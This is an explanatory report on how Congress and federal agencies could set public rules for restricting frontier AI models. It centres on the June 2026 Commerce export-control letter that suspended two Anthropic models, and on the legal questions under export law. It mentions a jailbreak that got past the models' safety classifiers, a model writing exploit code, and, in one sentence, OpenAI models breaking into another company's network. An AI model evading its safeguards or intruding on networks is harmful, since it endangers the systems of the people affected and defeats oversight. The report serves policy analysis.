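# How Congress and federal agencies could write public rules for restricting frontier AI models

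## What it means to restrict a frontier model, and who in Washington can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build or aim to build them, and the US government now treats the strongest as a security matter, mainly because they can find and exploit flaws in software. A model restriction is a government limit on developing, releasing, exporting, providing access to or continuing to run such a model. No federal statute was written for that purpose. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 through an unpublished letter, and five senators responded by calling for a public framework written with Congress. That framework would have to specify what the government may restrict, which legal instrument it should use, and which agency should be responsible.

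### Where a restriction can apply

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Most commercial customers never receive one. They send requests over a network to the developer's machines, which return the answers. A government can therefore step in at several points:

- Development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
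- Release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let a company train an advanced model but require approval before the company releases it, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
- Export of weights. A rule could require a licence before a company copies its weights to a data centre in another country.
- Remote access. A rule could make a developer turn away users in named countries, even though no copy of the model ever leaves the United States.
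- Access by some customers only. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for "trusted partners" who get a model early, and the government helps the developer choose them.
- Continued operation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a running system after certain catastrophic incidents.

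Some restrictions come too late to work. Once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, a shutdown order can reach the developer's own servers but not copies that others have downloaded. A limit on remote access is easier to reverse, but it depends on the developer knowing who its users are. A rule that covers only release leaves out models that a company keeps for its own use, such as to write code or help build the next model. Some of the 2026 bills try to close that gap. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House, would allow emergency orders against development, deployment and internal use.

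### The legal instruments

The table runs from the most durable instrument to the least.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution | Yes |
| Regulation | An agency, using a power that a statute gives it | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts | Yes, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal |
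| Executive order | The president | The same president or a later one, by signature; Congress, where it has power over the subject; courts | Normally, in the Federal Register |
| Letter to one company | An agency, under a statute or regulation | The agency; a court, where the law allows a challenge | Often not |
| Voluntary agreement | The government and the companies | Either side, by walking away | Only if the parties choose |

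An executive order can take effect immediately, but it directs federal agencies and binds a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. Accordingly, Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law and with money that Congress has appropriated, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president can also quickly rescind an order. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

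In a more recent example, Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official use. He could not change the US Code by order. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence for now and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to send Congress a proposed replacement.

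A letter to one company ranks low in the table, but it can have more immediate effect than an executive order. In export control, the usual form is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for named transactions. The penalties come from the statute and regulations behind the letter. Its weakness is that it is not public. Rival developers with similar models cannot read it to learn what would bring the same treatment and plan accordingly, and Congress cannot examine it unless someone provides a copy.

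The present system relies mostly on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord itself cannot penalize a company that misses those dates, though the company will face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

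A voluntary arrangement also does not have to be public. The administration finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not released the text in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

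### Delegation and rulemaking

Congress seldom writes technical detail into a statute. It usually states a purpose, sets limits and directs an agency to fill in the rest by regulation, an arrangement lawyers call delegation. The case for delegation is strong with AI, because only Congress can change a capability threshold fixed in a statute, while an agency can revise one set by regulation without waiting for Congress to vote. But the more Congress leaves open, the less control it has and the more the outcome depends on who runs the agency.

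The original FRONTIER Act is an example of how a bill can divide rulemaking between Congress and an agency. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill sets how long emergency orders last (45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one) and caps fines at $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches and $10 million under the emergency provisions. It leaves a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, set the rules for licensing outside assessors, and update the thresholds that determine which developers and models the law covers. Under the narrower AI Incident Reporting Act, Commerce would likewise decide which models and developers are covered, while Congress would set the seven-day deadline for reporting an incident.

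The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, delegates much more authority. It would allow a federal testing centre to limit how fast companies' models grow in capability and to require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough power to ban fully automated AI research. If they are right, an agency could make one of the largest decisions in AI policy under a fairly general grant of authority.

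Courts review how Congress grants power to agencies. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that most statutes pass. Two recent lines of cases constrain agencies more. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A bill meant to let the Commerce Department halt a model would therefore be safer if it granted that power explicitly.

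Agencies normally write rules under delegated power through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, and anyone may comment. It then considers the comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The procedure gives officials facts they lack and creates a record for courts to review, but it often takes a year or more. The Act allows exceptions, including for "good cause", such as an emergency, and for military and foreign affairs functions.

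Agencies that cannot wait sometimes issue an interim rule, which takes effect before the usual process is complete. Commerce issued one on 16 November 2026 to deal with Chinese AI developers who rented access to restricted chips through data centres outside China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Delay is also a concern for rules on models, because most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call that wait the draft's biggest problem.

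### The agencies, the White House and the committees

The Commerce Department matters most, because it holds the existing export powers and the leading bills would put the new regulator there. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. The bureau writes the rules, grants or refuses licences, and keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Most of its AI work so far has concerned chips rather than models.

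Commerce also includes the government's main civilian office for testing AI models, which is part of NIST. Until autumn 2026 the office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation remains in use. The office recently worked with the company Scale AI to develop 600 chemistry questions for measuring how models handle requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

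The centre is small for the role that some of the bills would give it. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and prominence. A statute that relies on the centre for independent testing would probably have to secure both its budget and its independence.

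Three other agencies have a part in the administration's current system. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, judges whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

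Inside the White House, the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology advises on the technology, and the national security adviser brings in the defence and intelligence agencies. Since October 2026, a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has also reported to the president and his chief of staff. Trump announced it without saying what authority it would have. Its first job is to recommend, within 120 days, what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters.

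Responsibility in Congress is just as scattered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls. House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce deal with most regulation of technology companies, and Senate Commerce shares oversight of NIST with House Science. The homeland security committees oversee CISA, and the armed services committees write the annual defence bill, to which members often attach technology provisions. A frontier-model statute could involve all of these committees. A single select committee on AI would be one way to consolidate responsibility, but Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, write that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

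### Bills are designs, not law

Steptoe's selective tracker, last updated on 3 August 2026, lists dozens of AI bills and marks one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them, but it does not address how capable a model is, and Executive Order 14409 expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. That leaves older law, above all the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote for sensitive technology in general.

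Three proposals stood out in early December 2026: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI draft and a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan is now advancing without Obernolte's formal support. All of them, by Hashim and colleagues' account, would create a regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. (Senator Mark Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a separate proposal, built around testing led by NIST.)

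None of them is likely to become law in its present form. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A member who still wants it must reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, where it goes back to committee and Democrats will hold both chambers. This applies even to bills that have passed one chamber, such as the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that the House passed in June 2026. The annual defence bill is the most likely exception in the final weeks, but the AI provisions that members were pressing to add to it in November dealt with chip exports, not models.

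## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department issued its order against the two Anthropic models under the Export Control Reform Act, and the controls lasted 18 days. The department never published the letter containing the order, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporters who saw copies and from the government and Anthropic, whose accounts conflict on several important points.

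### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since it claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

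A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times that the release was coming, and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval.

Two days later, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

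On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. But an Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., Fable's users had lost access.

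### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the is-informed letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account of a copy in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times). The requirement also covered deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost the right to use the models they worked on. Lutnick wrote that a breach would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026).

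The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. But Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics. These accounts are compatible if the letter named the risk but gave no evidence for it.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the 2018 Act, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in particular countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Export control specialists also question whether either power covers a model that customers use only remotely.

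The order targeted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell users' nationalities in real time. A company can enforce a ban on named countries, though imperfectly, by blocking connections from them, and Anthropic already barred users in China. This order instead depended on each user's nationality, so it covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle but not an American at the next desk. Because it took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

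Commerce could have reduced the damage by waiting a few days or by licensing organisations instead of individuals. Two weeks later, it did license organisations.

### The dispute over the bypass

The administration mainly accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged on 13 June that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of requests, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company ever refused to fix anything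 and said officials had given it no details to act on.

According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The organisation was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the provider's access without needing a threat. Albergotti's source said suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the June order, but an Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised it in the talks about the jailbreak.

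Some of the complaints were about how Anthropic's leaders behaved. One official claimed that nobody could reach Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to "an attitude fix". A company's attitude is a poor basis for a rule because a rival developer cannot check its own model against it.

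In its defence, Anthropic said on 12 June that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

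By the end of the month, Anthropic had run comparisons in which three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company also disclosed that its first statement had left out a case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

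Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter urging Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. The letter had 54 signatures at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories argued the Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders. They also asked the government to commit to an open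 and scientific process for assessing AI risks.

The main dispute is over how much the bypass unlocked. Fox Business reported that it opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, while Anthropic says it exposed none unique to Mythos. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account, though the comparisons are the company's own and it had just filed confidentially to go public. Government testers also seem to have been reassured. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

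The officials' alarm was still understandable. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, and on that Friday officials could not rule out that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one. That uncertainty might justify a short pause while experts checked, but it is a much weaker argument for a worldwide order with no end date.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined them. Talks continued almost daily.

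On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Approving whole organisations avoided having to check each person's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

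The requirement for Fable 5 remained, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That sequence is easier to understand given that Mythos 5 went to a known list of institutions, while Fable 5 was available to anyone with an account.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to the company's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments.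 He wrote on X that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute required Anthropic to obtain approval.

Accounts differ on what stayed restricted after 1 July. The National Law Review described Mythos as still limited to approved US institutions. Anthropic similarly said that a set of US organisations had access and that it was still talking with the government about adding other partners at home and abroad. But export controls no longer required this limit. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew the controls in the June 12 letter and ended the licence requirement for both models. Mythos 5 had been available only to selected partners from the start, and it stayed that way under an arrangement that Anthropic coordinated with officials. Outsiders cannot tell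 how much of that arrangement was the company's choice.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Without issuing an order, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

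OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter. It had been previewing the model to the government for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company released the model broadly on 9 July.

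The delay was under two weeks, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But the arrangement is hard to call fully voluntary, because Commerce had forced a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had already told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not risk defying the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Developers cannot use either statement to measure whether their next model reaches that level.

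### The senators' nine questions

On 18 June, while the order was still in force, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about its legal basis and the evidence for it. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested a response by 26 June in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

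The broader request came on 3 August from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They wrote to the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but faulted it for being passive, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into another company's network. They objected to restrictions that nobody outside the talks could predict, and wanted a framework set out in statute.

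The text published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) contains nine questions. Turned into requirements, they make a checklist for any public framework, set out here with the June events that bear on each:

1. Publish the process and standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, whether the limit falls on development, release, export, access or continued use. In June the only public threshold was an anonymous official's reference to the level of Mythos.
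2. Name the legal authority for each kind of restriction, and say whether export controls will apply to foreign nationals inside the United States.
3. Identify which agencies and officials assess the risk and which make the decision. Amazon's warning went to the Treasury, Commerce signed the Anthropic letters, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI.
4. Say whether independent experts can take part in testing models, in what role and under what authority. Moussouris saw the Amazon report only because Anthropic chose to show it to her.
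5. Give the company notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for its trade secrets, deadlines, a way to fix the problem and a route of appeal. Set a standard for emergencies too. By Anthropic's account it had 90 minutes and no written evidence.
6. Set criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions. These should separate an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability and from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk, and should treat developers with comparable models alike.
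7. State the legal basis for any change to a model that officials ask for, even informally, and keep a record that satisfies the laws on public records and agency procedure. This matters most when a penalty is the alternative, as it was while Anthropic built its new classifier.
8. Avoid cutting off American customers, allies, operators of critical infrastructure and foreign employees who pose no risk.
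9. Assess whether the restrictions could push customers towards Chinese or other foreign models, and plan to prevent it.

The sixth item is probably the hardest to write. As a starting point, Anthropic has proposed a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. But the system was drafted by companies it would apply to, so it needs outside testing before a regulator relies on it. It also would not settle how high a score justifies a shutdown.

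The senators' list also leaves open which standards Congress should put in the statute, which ones an agency should write, and who should make the final decision when agencies disagree.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, within 30 days of receipt, which put the deadline in early September. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reported that none of the recipients immediately responded to a reporter's request for comment, though that does not show whether they later answered the senators. The administration had still not published its testing framework in September, so developers and the public could not check it against the senators' first question.

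## What export control law already lets the Commerce Department do

The legal authority for the June letter came from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS's rules for carrying out the Act. ECRA gives the president broad power over "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Commerce can use ECRA to control what goes to a foreign country or a foreign person, and some of what Americans do for foreign weapons programmes and security services, but not to stop a company from training a model or selling it to other Americans.

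### How a dual-use control works

An exporter must first determine whether its product is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and technology located in the United States, American products abroad, and some foreign products that depend on American parts or know-how. They exclude most software and technology that the owner has published.

The exporter then looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, which is public. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. The letter D would mean software, and E would mean technology. A product that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99, and most EAR99 products need no licence.

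Whether a listed product needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. Some buyers and some uses, such as missile development, trigger a licence requirement even for EAR99 products. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

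These rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a French engineer in Texas has exported it to France, though U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Most of this system consists of published lists and rules that a company can check before it ships anything. The is-informed letter is an exception, because BIS can use one to impose a licence requirement at once, without notice and comment, according to Lawfare, which argues that the June order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about exports of certain products to China, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. Nvidia's chips were clearly items, and shipping them to China was clearly an export. It was less settled whether the letter to Anthropic involved an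 item or an export.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick's first legal ground was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" and works in two stages.

In the first, the president leads a continuing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain older control lists do not cover. Officials must draw on public and classified information and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

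In the second stage, Commerce controls the technology that the agencies have identified. It can publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly approved the use of is-informed letters. But this power covers only technology "identified pursuant to" the first stage, which includes public comment. On the most natural reading, Commerce must still complete that stage, but it can skip a second round of comment on the control itself.

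The government's best answer is that an interim control is meant for urgent cases and would be of little use if officials first had to spend months collecting comments. The statute calls the process "ongoing" and does not say that comment must come before an interim measure, so Commerce could argue that it may act first and take comments afterwards.

Commerce could also point to its November 2018 consultation, in which BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence and machine learning. But that was years before models like Mythos 5 existed, and the agencies never publicly identified frontier models as a result. A congressional advisory commission criticised Commerce for collecting comments and then doing nothing further, in a report summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies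 Still Not in Place*.

BIS later used section 4817 for a few narrow technologies, including software for designing the most advanced chips, through rules it published in 2022 after an international agreement. This fits how lawyers read the section when it was new. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), from the law firm Akin Gump, described an "interagency, regular order process", which is very different from a private letter with a same-day deadline.

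Section 4817 has other limits that would affect a control on models. When Commerce sets the level of control, it must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who would use the technology and for what, which makes a single worldwide requirement hard to justify. It may not control material that the emergency economic powers law exempts, including "informational materials" such as publications and films. An AI company could argue that a model's written answers belong in that category. The State Department must propose each identified technology to the relevant international control groups. Commerce must report to Congress every 180 days on its actions under the section, so Congress could learn from those reports if Commerce relies on it again.

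### Whether a model is "technology"

Section 4817 covers only technology. ECRA defines the term to include information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR use "required" in place of "necessary". The blueprint for a turbine blade clearly qualifies. A general-purpose model is harder to fit into this definition because it is not a set of instructions for making or using any one product. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, points out that the letter did not identify which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for.

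The government's strongest argument starts with the weights, which are information and are plausibly necessary for the model's "use" because nobody can run it without them. BIS had taken roughly this position in January 2025, when it listed the weights of some advanced models as technology, under code 4E091. A court could well accept this argument for a company that sends a copy of its weights abroad. The letter went further by treating the model itself as the controlled item, which Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never done before.

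Commerce could instead call a model software, which the EAR also cover. That would be enough for the letter's other legal ground, the military-intelligence rule, which applies to any item subject to the EAR. But to reach foreign engineers in Anthropic's American offices, Commerce needs the model to count as technology or source code, because the deemed-export rule covers those but not software in the compiled form that a computer runs.

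According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Anthropic could plausibly rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software. The exclusion would not help if the weights are the controlled item, because Anthropic never published the weights of either model. But the government's broader theory may strengthen the company's case. If letting someone use a model counts as releasing it, then offering Fable 5 to anyone with an account looks much more like publication. The same argument could not apply to Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

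### Whether remote use is an export

This is the weakest part of the government's case, mainly because of BIS's own statements to companies. Customers used Fable 5 only over a network and never received its weights or source code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Seventeen years later, Anthropic had to shut off access for all its users because it could not check their nationality.

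Under a second opinion, issued in January 2011, a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT administrators who could see customers' controlled data, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) reported. The opinion covered only that data. A foreign employee's access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The June letter's legal basis is therefore stronger for Anthropic's foreign researchers, at least those who could inspect or copy the weights, than for its customers.

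The third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to an AI service. It concerns online stores where customers use an application on the seller's servers without downloading it. BIS found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context", which leaves room for the government to apply export controls.

On that basis, the government could argue that a model's answers are exports. If a foreign user asks Mythos 5 for a working exploit and receives one, technical information has crossed a border. With enough answers, a rival may also be able to train its own model to copy some of the original's abilities, a technique called distillation. The opinions also bind BIS less than a regulation would. Each applies to the facts one company described, and in the 2009 case the provider could not see what customers were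 running, whereas Anthropic monitors its conversations with classifiers.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives a more practical version of the government's case. In this version, if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the release first and settle the technical questions later.

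These arguments might support a control on some answers, but they do not easily extend to every use of a model, since most requests involve nothing sensitive. A French user who asks Fable 5 to shorten a cover letter receives no controlled technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding laws about transfers to cover mere usage. An agency may change its interpretation, but it should normally acknowledge and explain the change. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote, after the June order.

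### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would fill much of this gap. It is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had still not passed the Act in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends.

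The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities Commerce can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The foreign person does not have to be abroad, so a Canadian engineer in Seattle who uses a server in Virginia could fit the definition.

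Commerce would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed before it issued rules, though the committees could not veto them. It would have to explain the security risk, how the rules address it and how they could affect the economy.

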